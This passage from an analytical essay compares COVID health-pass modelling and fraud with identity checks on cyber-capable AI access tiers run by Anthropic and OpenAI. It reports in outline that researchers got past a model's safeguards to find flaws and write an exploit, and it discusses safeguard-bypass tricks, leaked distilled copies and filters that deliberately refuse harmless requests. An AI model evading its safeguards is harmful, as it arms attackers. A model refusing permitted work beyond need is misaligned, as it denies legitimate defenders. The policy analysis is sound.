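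In the model, the Delta variant had an R0 of 6, and the vaccine prevented 79% or 60% of infections, depending on the brand. The share of people who never got vaccinated was either 12%, as in the United Kingdom in mid-2021, or 30%, as in France. Immunity lasted 500 days on average, or 200 in the pessimistic version.

With an R0 of 6 and the better vaccine, critical coverage is 105%, so Delta would have kept spreading in this model even if everyone had accepted the vaccine and immunity had never faded. After allowing for refusal and fading, Krueger and colleagues found that only 46% of the population would be immune in the long run in their main scenario. To keep the outbreak shrinking, restrictions on everyone would have to cut transmission by 69%. Doubling the speed of vaccination and revaccination lowered that to 62%. The worst combination they tried needed an 80% cut according to their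 table, although their formula gives 78% for the same inputs.

In one scenario, restrictions were set at 0.77 for the general population and 0.55 among pass holders. People still waiting for a vaccine drove a small first wave. Pass holders whose vaccine had not worked or whose immunity had faded then drove a much larger one. Their passes were still valid, so they went on mixing freely.

Krueger and colleagues also scored the benefit of passes from 0 to 1. The score reached about 0.8 for the earlier Alpha variant but no more than 0.23 for Delta. A score of 0.23 means that the outbreak eventually shrinks under 23% of the possible combinations of rules for holders and non-holders, not that passes prevent 23% of infections.

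The model has no age groups or seasons, and it assumes a constant vaccination rate, so it leaves out the extra vaccinations that real passes prompted. It is therefore good evidence that relaxing the rules for pass holders was risky under Delta, but a poor guide to whether introducing passes did more good than harm.

In *Effective mathematical modelling of health passes during a pandemic*, Hohenegger, Cacciapaglia and Sannino (2022) were more optimistic. They estimated that cutting unvaccinated people's contacts by roughly 20–40% could have stopped the wave building in Germany in summer 2021. A pass that also accepted tests would have had to cut the contacts it restricted by about twice as much.

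The difference comes from whom each pass restricts. A vaccine-only pass limits all unvaccinated people, whether or not they are infected. If each of them keeps 70% of their usual contacts, meetings between two of them fall to 49% of the usual number, because both people have to be there. A pass that accepts tests limits only the unvaccinated people who are infectious, so it doesn't have this double effect. But a vaccine-only pass gives people less reason to get tested, which could leave more infections undetected. Hohenegger and colleagues did only preliminary work on that problem.

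The 20–40% figure is a cut in all of a person's contacts, and restaurants and concerts may not account for that large a share. The forecast behind the figure was also very uncertain. It was fitted to six weeks of data, and its estimates of the coming wave ranged from about 175,000 to 2.5 million infections.

The Delft-led team modelled the places people go in more detail. Starting from an R of 1.05, it applied passes to half of all contacts at work and in places such as shops and restaurants. The 3G rule lowered R to 0.98 and the 2G rule to 0.93, after allowing for substitute meetings. Testing everybody lowered it to 0.82. Boosters for everyone already vaccinated would have lowered it to 0.80 without any pass.

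Under Omicron, testing everyone would have reduced R by 44.9% at best. The team probably measured that reduction against a fully open society, where its figures imply an R of about 3. With tests required everywhere except homes and schools, R would still have been 1.68. The same percentage reduction would bring an R of 1.8 just below 1, but 1.8 is probably the wrong starting point.

The Tony Blair Institute, which argued for passes, estimated in 2021 that requiring them at large events could prevent between a quarter and a third of England's projected cases. This can be consistent with the leaked government estimate that passes would lower R by 1–5%, because small reductions in R compound. If a pass lowers R by 5%, the sixth round of infections is 26% smaller than it would have been and the eighth is 34% smaller. Those rounds come after about five and seven weeks, assuming six days per round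 as Krueger and colleagues did. If the pass lowers R by only 1%, the eighth round is 8% smaller. The institute's estimate is therefore plausible at the top of the government's range but much too high at the bottom.

### Why most AI misuse has no threshold

Small reductions in transmission compound because infections cause more infections. AI misuse mostly doesn't spread this way. Someone who uses a model to break into a company doesn't cause a predictable number of other people to do the same. If an access check stops 5% of attempts every month, the reduction stays at 5% instead of growing.

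Immunity also protects bystanders, because a chain of infection can end at a vaccinated person. Verification has no such effect, since verified users don't block other people's attacks. Even if a developer verified a million honest security researchers, someone with a stolen account or an ungated model would be as dangerous as before. The share of users who have passed a check is therefore a very poor measure of safety.

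Misuse does spread, because criminals copy each other, sell tools and post tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, but it has no steady rate of spread from which to calculate an R. A trick posted on a popular forum may reach thousands of people in a day, and the developer may then block it for all of them at once. Those people haven't become immune, because they can try the next trick. An epidemic model might suit a particular criminal market for a while, but nobody could use it to calculate a safe level of user coverage.

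Cheating may also matter more for AI access than it did for health passes. The Dutch modellers found that fraud affected the results of 2G and 3G much less than vaccine protection did. In a full bar, a few people with forged certificates barely change the average risk, because some legitimate visitors are infectious too. On an AI access tier, nearly all legitimate users may be harmless, so the few who cheat could account for most of the danger.

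These are inferences from how the models work. No study seems to have tried to measure a reproduction number for AI misuse.

### Harms that need only one success

For some harms, the important question is whether anyone succeeds at all. Examples might be an attack that shuts down a national payment system, or the theft of a secret that nobody can make secret again. If N people each try once, independently, and each has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

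1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A gate that halves each attacker's chance to 0.5% lowers the overall chance to 39%, a reduction of less than half. Lowering it to 10% would require cutting each attacker's original chance by about 90%.

More attempts make the problem worse. With 1,000 attempts, halving each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.5% lowers the probability of at least one success only from over 99.9% to 99.3%. The expected number of successes still halves, from ten to five. The gate's value therefore depends on the harm. Five ransomware attacks are much better than ten, but the gate achieves almost nothing if a single success is enough to cause the disaster.

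The probability of at least one success falls smoothly as p falls, with no threshold like R = 1, below which an outbreak dies out. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but they often won't be. Attempts that rely on the same trick tend to succeed or fail together. For the same average p, this correlation makes at least one success less likely, but when one attempt succeeds, many others tend to succeed too.

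### Patching against computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, so it has a reproduction number. A patch, which repairs the flaw that the worm exploits, is the equivalent of a vaccine. If an attacker used AI to find a flaw and build a worm around it, the share of machines already patched could matter much as vaccine coverage does.

Researchers have applied epidemic models to malware for decades. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks* (2026) describes two common versions, one in which a patched machine is permanently immune and another in which a cleaned machine can be reinfected, for example because the patch was incomplete or the user keeps turning protection off.

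*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) derives the critical share for the second kind. If all machines have roughly the same number of connections, the share is 1 − λc/λ, where λ is the worm's rate of spread and λc is the rate below which it dies out. This is the epidemic formula with λ/λc in place of R0.

The internet, however, has a few machines with an enormous number of connections. In that case, λc is the average number of connections per machine divided by the average of the squared connection counts. In a network of 1,000 machines where 999 have four connections and one has 500, the hub makes the threshold about 13 times lower than if the same connections were spread evenly, because squaring gives the hub so much weight. In an infinitely large network with enough hubs, the threshold falls to zero, and random patching stops the worm only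 if every machine is patched.

Patching the most connected machines, or hubs, first works far better than patching at random. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations, protecting about 16% of machines in this way was enough. The advantage is smaller in networks without hubs. *Eradicating Computer Viruses on Networks* (2012) examined a network in which machines have similar numbers of connections, and found that random protection had to reach nearly 80% of machines and targeted protection about 65%.

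Computer virus records from 1996 to 2000 give the hub model some support. Typical lifetimes for virus families ranged from about six to 14 months, although antivirus software could usually detect a new virus within days or weeks. Surviving viruses typically infected no more than about one machine in a thousand. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's hub model explains such low but lasting infection, whereas a model without hubs can do so only if every virus happens to spread at almost exactly the threshold rate.

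Anthropic chose partners whose code many others rely on, which looks like an attempt to protect the hubs. The comparison is loose, because the simulations patched highly connected machines, whereas Anthropic's partners write widely used software. A fix to the source code protects users only once they install it. The 16% figure also comes from one simulated network at one rate of spread, so it would be a mistake to use it as a target for the real internet.

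Timing matters as much as coverage. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* compares the speed of different patching schemes with that of a spreading worm, assuming that every machine is vulnerable until someone patches it. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* leaves out the patching of healthy machines because it is often much slower than the worm. If patching is that slow, only the patches that people install before the worm starts can count towards the threshold. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, if they use it to install repairs. By August 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel (the core program) of one popular operating system. Each flaw could help an intruder gain greater control of a machine, and OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and fix them.

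Defender coverage is therefore the best candidate for an epidemic-style threshold in AI misuse, but only for attacks that spread by themselves. When an attacker targets one hospital, a patch at another doesn't protect it, so each extra organisation that patches removes roughly its own share of the risk. Even for worms, the comparison with biology has limits. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics in Networks* (2013) warns that models adapted from biology miss important features of computer viruses, and examines one of them, defences that change while the virus is spreading.

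### Models behind a check, and copies of them

Coverage can also mean the share of capable models that require user verification. Suppose nine of the ten models that can write a certain kind of exploit require it. Coverage is then 90%, but a determined attacker needs only the tenth model. Each additional gated model may still help a little against people who give up after the first refusal.

The gating threshold for determined attackers, if there is one, is close to 100% of capable models. Below that, protection depends mostly on how capable the best ungated model is. Adding a check to the second-best model achieves little if anyone can use the best one. If the only ungated model is much weaker than the rest, the gates may protect people well even though the share of models gated is the same.

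Distillation makes this kind of coverage fragile. If someone with a verified account distils a gated model and publishes the copy with open weights, anyone can use the copy without verification and build further ungated models from it.

This resembles contagion, but an R for models, defined as the average number of new ungated sources that each source creates, would have no useful threshold. Infected people recover and computers can be cleaned, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In the worm models, the rate of spread is the rate of infection divided by the rate of cure, so almost any infection persists if the rate of cure is close to zero.

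A developer's best chance is therefore to prevent the first leak. Distillation usually takes many outputs, so monitoring may detect it, and the copy gets only some of the original's abilities. Copies also become less useful for attack as defenders fix the flaws those copies can find. All of this delays misuse, but there is still no safe percentage of gated models.

### A formula for the harm that remains

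Without a threshold to aim for, a designer can still add up the ways around a gate. The following formula is a simple piece of accounting devised for this comparison, and nobody has tested it against data. It sets the harm that malicious users would do with unrestricted access at 1. The harm that remains once the gate is in place is then

Residual harm = f·d + x·m + (1 − f − x)·s·u

- f is the share of malicious attempts that get in with false credentials, and d is the share of those that monitoring misses.
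- x is the share that get in through exemption routes, and m is the share of those that monitoring misses.
- s is the share of blocked people who switch to another model.
- u is the harm they can do with that model, relative to the gated one.

Suppose that 5% of malicious attempts use false credentials and monitoring misses half of them. Another 2% use an exemption and are not monitored. Of the people the gate blocks, 80% switch to a model that lets them do 40% as much harm. As fractions of the harm expected without the gate, these three routes contribute 0.025, 0.020 and 0.298. The total is 0.34, so the gate prevents about 66% of the harm.

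If the other model lets them do 80% as much harm, the last part doubles and the same gate prevents only 36%. The table shows results for other inputs. All the inputs are illustrative, not estimates of a real system.

| Inputs | Residual harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, u = 0.4 | 0.34 | 66% |
| Better alternative model, u = 0.8 | 0.64 | 36% |
| Starting case with twice the false credentials, f = 0.10 | 0.35 | 65% |
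| Starting case with twice the exemptions, x = 0.04 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Almost no alternative, u = 0.05 | 0.08 | 92% |
| Almost no alternative and twice the false credentials | 0.11 | 89% |

In the starting case, doubling the number of false credentials hardly changes the amount of harm, because most people the gate stops do harm with another model anyway. When people have almost no alternative model, false credentials and exemptions account for more than half the remaining harm. A developer whose model is far ahead of the rest therefore has the most to gain from strict identity checks and few exemptions. If a similar model is freely available, stricter checks mainly inconvenience honest users.

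The formula assumes that people caught by monitoring give up, but many would switch models, as people turned away by the gate may do. With u at 0.8, the formula therefore gives an average harm of 0.5 units for someone using a false credential and 0.64 for someone turned away, which implies that the developer should let impostors in and watch them. Adding f·(1 − d)·s·u accounts for the people who switch after being caught and removes that implication. The results barely change, from 66% to 65% in the starting case and from 36% to 34% with the better alternative.

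Counting every attempt equally is a bigger problem. A skilled criminal group is probably more likely than a bored teenager to buy a convincing identity, and can do more damage with the access it gains. A designer should weight each share of attempts by the harm involved, because a check that stops 93% of attempts may stop much less than 93% of the danger. The formula also leaves out how the check helps or harms honest users. Verified defenders may repair flaws, which reduces the harm any attacker can do, but flaws may stay open when the check wrongly refuses a defender.

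For harms that need only one success, the formula can be used in the earlier calculation if u is the relative chance of success with the other model. With 100 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success without the gate, the gate lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 29% in the starting case, and to 47% with the better alternative.

All the inputs change over time, and u is likely to change fastest. If Anthropic was right that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, the harm that blocked users can do elsewhere will rise over that period unless those companies add their own checks. A gate that prevents two thirds of the harm at launch could prevent about one third a year later, even if its developer runs it just as carefully.

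## What an AI access check proves and whom it wrongly refuses

A health pass could ignore motives, because someone who got vaccinated only to go dancing was as well protected as someone who wanted the vaccine anyway. Motives do matter when a developer checks an AI user's identity, because a thief can pass the check and still intend to steal, though the developer then has a name on file.

Recording users' names may be useful. People who know that a developer could give their name to the police have a reason to behave, and if they misbehave anyway, investigators have a place to start. The threat of being identified will probably deter a security consultant with a career to lose much more than a hacker who works for a government, and it won't deter somebody using another person's passport.

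### Identity, affiliation, competence and authorisation

Proof of identity shows that an applicant is a particular, real person, and proof of affiliation shows that they belong to a particular organisation. Proof of competence, such as a professional certificate, shows that they can do security work, and proof of authorisation shows that the owner of a computer system has allowed them to test it.

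Authorisation matters most of the four, because it is often the only difference between a crime and a penetration test, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. It is also the hardest to check. Permission covers one system for a limited time, but access to a tier can last for months and cover many jobs. An AI developer can read the tester's contract with a client when the tester applies, but will struggle to tell three months later whether the server under attack belongs to that client.

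Competence is weak evidence that an applicant can be trusted, because the people who could do the most damage are competent too. Checking it helps mainly when applicants show it through a public record of security work, which takes years to build and which most criminals would rather not have.

None of the four shows directly whether a person is dangerous, the way a negative COVID test briefly did. An AI developer has to infer this from the person's name, employer and record.

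### What Anthropic asks for

The basic check described in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* typically takes less than five minutes. The user shows a physical government photo ID and sometimes takes a live selfie, which a contractor called Persona compares with the ID. Photocopies, phone-based IDs, student cards and temporary paper IDs don't count. An organisation applying to the Cyber Verification Program also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes the security work they do.

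What happens next depends on the tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
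| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an established testing firm for one strong credential in its own name, such as accreditation from a body like CREST or recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must document its company's security programme, name the team's leader and show evidence of skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

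That confirmation is a promise, and the credentials listed for an established firm don't concern particular jobs. So even in a tier built for offensive work, Anthropic mostly checks affiliation and competence, and takes authorisation on trust. It verifies the organisation and the person who applies, but relies on the organisation's word that it runs background checks on its staff. The organisation can then add only members of the team named in its application.

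Specialized Access differs in that Anthropic reviews every application in depth with US government officials. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which of their tasks the Red Team tier blocks. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, because most people who defend a grid don't need to attack it.

Anthropic requires everyone in the programme, except organisations with a waiver, to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. In every tier it bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service to knock it offline), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule doesn't catch people who hide their intent.

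### What OpenAI asks for

Individual adults can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, though a few individuals may have Red as an exception. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than safety. It makes sense if the aim is to help defenders first, but it probably favours large, well-known organisations over competent but unknown applicants.

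Blue users get relaxed safeguards on several general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red users get them. Red also includes the specially trained GPT-5.6 Cyber, but an organisation needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, so the scheme is closer to three access levels than two.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI limits users to systems that they own, run or have explicit permission to test, but its published criteria are much vaguer. A small testing firm can tell from Anthropic's list roughly whether it qualifies, but not from OpenAI's factors. Attackers can't easily tell either, which may be partly intentional.

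Both programmes cover cybersecurity only. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every tier, so a biologist gains nothing from its programme. A tier for biology would need other evidence, such as a laboratory's safety approvals. The case for giving defenders a head start would probably be weaker in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Google Cloud sells access to all three tiers of Claude, but Anthropic decides which customers get them.

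### How many honest applicants a check refuses

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for an access tier, 100 of them are malicious, and a check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It would stop 90 attackers and refuse 4,995 honest people, so fewer than 2% of the people it turned away would be malicious. The check would still reduce the share of malicious users, from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those admitted.

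In general, if b is the malicious share of applicants, t the share of them that the check stops, and r the share of honest applicants it refuses, the number of honest refusals per attacker stopped is

r(1 − b)/(tb)

The result depends heavily on b, which no developer knows. If only 10 of the 100,000 applicants were malicious, the check would refuse about 555 honest people for each attacker it stopped. If 1,000 were malicious, it would refuse between five and six honest people per attacker.

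A developer can also choose how strict to make its check. The next table compares three checks on the original 100,000 applicants. All rates are illustrative.

| Check | Attackers stopped | Honest people refused | Honest refusals per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: stops 70%, refuses 1% | 70 | 999 | 14 |
| Middle: stops 90%, refuses 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 56 |
| Strict: stops 95%, refuses 15% | 95 | 14,985 | 158 |

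The averages in the last column make the strict check look better than it is. Moving from the middle check to the strict one stops five more attackers but refuses 9,990 more honest people, or 1,998 for each extra attacker. If a wrongful refusal costs an honest user $500 in lost work, the middle check costs about $28,000 per attacker stopped, while moving to the strict one costs about $1 million per extra attacker. That price might be well worth paying for a tier that could black out a city but far too high for one that helps people read malware.

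Some refused attackers will also do their damage with another model. If 80% of blocked attackers switch to a model that lets them do 40% as much harm, as in the earlier residual-harm example, turning an attacker away prevents 68% of the harm they would have done. The middle check then refuses about 82 honest people for each attacker's worth of harm it prevents.

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If everyone the middle check refused tried once more, and its errors were random, the number of honest applicants refused would fall from 4,995 to about 250, and the number of attackers admitted would rise from 10 to 19.

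Real errors aren't random, however, because an honest tester with no certificate will fail again for the same reason, and a determined attacker will come back with better paperwork. Both developers also exclude whole groups by rule. For example, a freelance penetration tester with 20 years' experience can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier or OpenAI's Red tier without an organisation, no matter how good their evidence is.

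A refused applicant loses less than someone turned away from a restaurant for lacking a health pass, because the applicant can still use the ordinary models. Anthropic also lets applicants who qualify for a lower tier use it while their review for a higher one continues. The lower tier is little help to someone whose job is writing exploits, but it is enough for many others.

### How many people a health pass had to exclude

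Epidemiologists have a similar measure for health passes. Prosser, Helfer and Streiner (2023), in *Estimating the risk reduction of isolation on COVID‐19 nonhousehold transmission*, calculated how many people without immunity a rule must keep out of a kind of place, on a given day, to prevent one transmission there. They called it the number needed to isolate, after the "number needed to treat" by which doctors judge medicines:

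NNI = 1/(infection risk × secondary attack rate)

The infection risk is the share of the population that is infectious that day. The secondary attack rate is the share of an infected person's contacts who catch the virus. Prosser and colleagues took attack rates from early in the pandemic and multiplied them by 1.97, because Delta spread about 97% more easily. This gave attack rates of 3.05% for casual contacts and 11.69% for social gatherings. As a check, the same method gave 32.6% for households, close to the 29.7% that other researchers had observed.

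In the United Kingdom, the median infection risk between September and November 2021 was 3.8%. At that risk, preventing one transmission would require excluding about 863 people for a day with casual contacts, or about 225 with social gatherings. At the EU median of 1.3%, the figures are about 2,520 and 660. Prosser and colleagues concluded that many regions would have had to exclude hundreds and sometimes thousands of people a day to prevent one transmission or one severe case.

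These numbers are probably too high, mainly because the formula applies the attack rate as if each infected person had only one contact. If 3.05% of contacts catch the virus and infections are independent, an infected person who meets ten people has about a 27% chance of infecting at least one of them. The British figure then falls from 863 to about 99. *Number needed to isolate* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, defends leaving out contact numbers on the ground that human behaviour is too complicated to model reliably. That is a fair worry, but leaving the number out amounts to setting it at one.

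The measure also counts only the first infection in a chain. At an R of 1, the true benefit over five rounds of infection is five times larger. The BMJ reported a related objection by the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris to a different paper, which had estimated how many people must be vaccinated to prevent one death. She said such numbers cannot account for transmission.

Another problem is that Prosser and colleagues, lacking separate figures, gave people without immunity the same infection risk as everyone else. The modelling study *Germany’s fourth COVID-19 wave was mainly driven by the unvaccinated* found that the unvaccinated minority caused most new cases as long as vaccines prevented at least 22% of infections, or at least 41% on more pessimistic assumptions. Fisman, Amoako and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of immune evasion, waning and boosting on dynamics of population mixing*,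 cite their earlier finding that vaccinated people's risk came disproportionately from contact with the unvaccinated. The journal later published Fisman, Amoako and colleagues (2025), *Correction*, after concerns about a definition and undeclared competing interests, but its editors upheld the overall conclusions.

Neither modelling study refutes Prosser and colleagues, because unvaccinated people can cause most infections even if each of them is very unlikely to infect anybody on a given day. Their share of infections matters for slowing an epidemic, while the risk from each person matters for deciding whether it is fair to exclude them. At least one error is also in the opposite direction, since the attack rates came from a time when almost nobody had immunity and therefore overstate how easily the virus would have spread among the largely vaccinated crowds of late 2021.

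The health figure of 863 counts exclusions per infection prevented, while the AI figure of 56 counts honest applicants refused per attacker stopped. Not every attacker would have succeeded, so these figures don't show that the AI check is 15 times better. If one in ten would have succeeded, the middle check prevents nine successful attacks and refuses 5,085 honest applicants, or 565 per attack prevented. The exclusions also differ in length. Keeping the same 863 people out for a month would prevent about 30 transmissions, whereas an AI refusal may last until the applicant finds better evidence.

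The AI check's main advantage over a vaccine-only pass is that it can screen people individually. An AI developer that refused all 100,000 applicants would turn away 999 honest people for every attacker, and screening them cuts that to 56. A rule that bars all individuals from a tier loses this advantage for everyone it covers.

### Errors that developers and users have reported

OpenAI has admitted that its verification process had a technical fault. After correcting it, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and invited some users to verify again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Its notice doesn't give a date or the number of accounts. The fault presumably let some people in without a proper check, so the company may have been right to remove access. But a defender who had done nothing wrong could still have lost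 the tool in the middle of a job.

People whom OpenAI refuses have little recourse. They can retry if the verification process allows it, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. Anthropic offers a form for people whose ID check fails and an appeal for people whose accounts it bans.

Complaints about Anthropic's checks concern Russian passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), relying on reporting by the news site Meduza, describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand who lost a paid Claude account immediately after submitting a passport. Anthropic had taken payment two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. These reports concern Claude accounts generally, not the cybersecurity tiers.

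The complaints don't show that nationality was the cause. Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens, and people whose passports caused no trouble have little reason to post about it. Anthropic does ban accounts created in places it doesn't support, which could explain some cases if the users signed up before moving abroad. An honest user who gets a vague notice about policy violations can't tell which fact to dispute.

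### When nationality became the test

In June 2026 the US government made nationality a condition of access, but Anthropic could not check it. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department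 had sent the directive.

Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", in the words of the Commerce Secretary's letter. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though it was still working to restore Mythos 5 for its wider group of partners.

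The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit. This is the company's own account, and it had an incentive to play the problem down, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

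Nationality was a poor basis for restricting access, because a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works for Americans and foreigners alike, and most foreigners aren't attackers. The government may have used export controls because it already had that power and could use it quickly. The order in which access returned fits verifying users better than it fits sorting them by nationality. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

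A developer facing the same order today would still have trouble blocking only the users it covers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A passport shows citizenship, but Anthropic's identity check also accepts driving licences, which usually don't. If a developer can't check an attribute, it can comply with a rule about it only by shutting everyone out.

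DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, but that it could reimpose them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that even US allies can lose access to a model overnight. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, but objects that companies set them without shared standards. It asks who decides, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic's October rules partly answer the question about criteria, but the US government's involvement in Specialized Access makes it harder to say who decides.

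### Why developers accept wrongful refusals

Anthropic refuses some harmless requests on purpose. Its automated filters have what it calls a safety margin, so they block requests that are probably harmless as well as those that look dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It reasoned that most tricks get a user only slightly past the filter, where a wide margin ensures they reach something harmless. Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate people, but defended it as necessary for offering the model's other abilities widely.

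Anthropic made this argument about requests, but it also applies to admitting users. A wrongly refused applicant can return with better documents, but nobody can take back a working exploit from an attacker. Strict admission also lets a developer relax the filters on users' work, because it trusts the people it has admitted. Keeping the checks secret frustrates honest applicants who fail them, but it makes it harder for impostors to learn what to fake.

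These reasons are good for the most dangerous tiers, where a single successful misuse could be disastrous, but weaker for routine defensive work, where a refusal may leave a flaw unfixed for an attacker to find.

Developers also have a reason to be strict that has little to do with danger. After the June directive, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, even though it maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. After losing its best product for more than two weeks over one disputed bypass, a company will probably accept many wrongful refusals to avoid another letter from the government, whether or not those refusals make anyone safer.

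## False, shared and stolen credentials

Someone a developer would refuse can try to get around its checks by applying under another name, stealing an account, or buying access from a person who has already passed. Health passes had the same weakness, and there are fairly detailed police and insurance records of how people cheated.

### Forged papers

In February 2021, before the EU certificate existed, the EU police agency Europol warned that criminals were selling fake negative tests at airports and stations in France, Britain and Spain (Campbell, 2021). Some forgers invented the whole result, while others changed the date on a genuine test, according to the European politician Bilbao Barandica (2021). American vaccination cards were also easy to copy. *COVID-19 Health Passes* describes a New Jersey woman who sold several hundred fakes at $200 each, some to hospital and nursing-home staff.

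The EU's signed QR code stopped simple copying wherever staff scanned it, so forgers faked the paperwork that people exchanged for a code instead. An EU official told Fortune (2021) that the certificate itself was secure, but told member states to check the documents used to obtain it.

German pharmacies converted paper vaccination booklets into QR codes. According to *Gefälschte Impfpässe* (Kahnt, 2021), a question in the Hesse state parliament, most of the forged booklets that came to light were discovered at pharmacy counters. If a forgery fooled the pharmacist, its holder received a genuine code that no scanner would reject. In one search in Kassel, police found about 800 blank booklets along with vaccine stickers and false stamps.

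### Real signatures on false records

To issue a vaccination certificate, a health worker logged in to a national system and entered the person's name, the vaccine and the date. A central server then signed the record with the issuer's secret key. *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in detail. The server couldn't verify that an injection had taken place, so anyone with a health worker's login could obtain a properly signed certificate for a vaccination that never happened, without access to the secret key.

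The signature was therefore no defence against a corrupt nurse, or against a thief using an honest nurse's account.

COVID certificates in the names of Mickey Mouse and Adolf Hitler raised fears that someone had compromised the signing keys. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) found no reason to believe this had happened. According to the Commission, individual staff at authorised issuers were typically responsible for the "small number" of fraudulent certificates.

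Le Quotidien du pharmacien's *300 000 faux passes supprimés* (2022) reported that France's national health insurer was about to deactivate more than 300,000 false passes. The insurer had found doctors who appeared to have vaccinated tens of thousands of people but denied giving a single dose. Another article in the same publication explained that organised groups had been using the doctors' professional card numbers. Police suspected one network of producing more than 110,000 passes in this way. According to the publication, that case began with a complaint by a nurse whose account had issued vaccination records in bulk, although he had never given a COVID vaccine.

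The Commission may have been comparing the fraud with the 1.72 billion certificates that member states had issued by then. Even 300,000 is only about 0.02% of that total, but most of those certificates were duplicates, renewals or test certificates, so the comparison makes fraud look rarer than it was.

Italian criminals also stole logins. The Polizia Postale, the police force responsible for online crime, found a group that had tricked pharmacists into giving it access to the health systems of six regions. The official checking app accepted the passes the group created. Some health workers took part willingly, and in a case involving a nurse in Ancona, prosecutors digitally seized the suspects' passes so that they stopped working, according to the Polizia di Stato (2022).

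A senior officer told the police magazine Poliziamoderna, in *Truffe a colpi di bit*, that nearly all the people selling false passes on messaging apps were swindlers. They charged €100–200, collected the buyer's identity papers and delivered no pass. Some then blackmailed the buyer.

Georgoulias and colleagues found a similar mixture on 17 dark web marketplaces and 10 independent shops. Prices ranged from $39 to almost $2,800, and most sellers had no sales history. One newcomer advertised with a real person's valid certificate, which that person had shown publicly for work. But another shop displayed certificates for apparently fictional people, and several of them passed both the French and the Danish checking apps. The shop's promotional video showed a sales page with more than 1,700 sales and over $450,000 in revenue. Those figures roughly match its price of €250 per certificate, but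 the sellers had an incentive to inflate them. The certificates that passed are better evidence, though they don't prove that customers received working ones.

### Borrowed passes and the limits of the counts

A vaccinated person could lend a friend their genuine pass, and this worked wherever staff didn't compare the name on it with an identity card. French police had fined 1,919 people for lending a pass by 30 December 2021, according to the interior minister's reply to Colombani's National Assembly question, *Lutte contre la fraude aux passes sanitaires* (2022). In January 2022 France raised the usual on-the-spot fine for lending from €135 to €1,000 (Ministère de la Justice, 2022).

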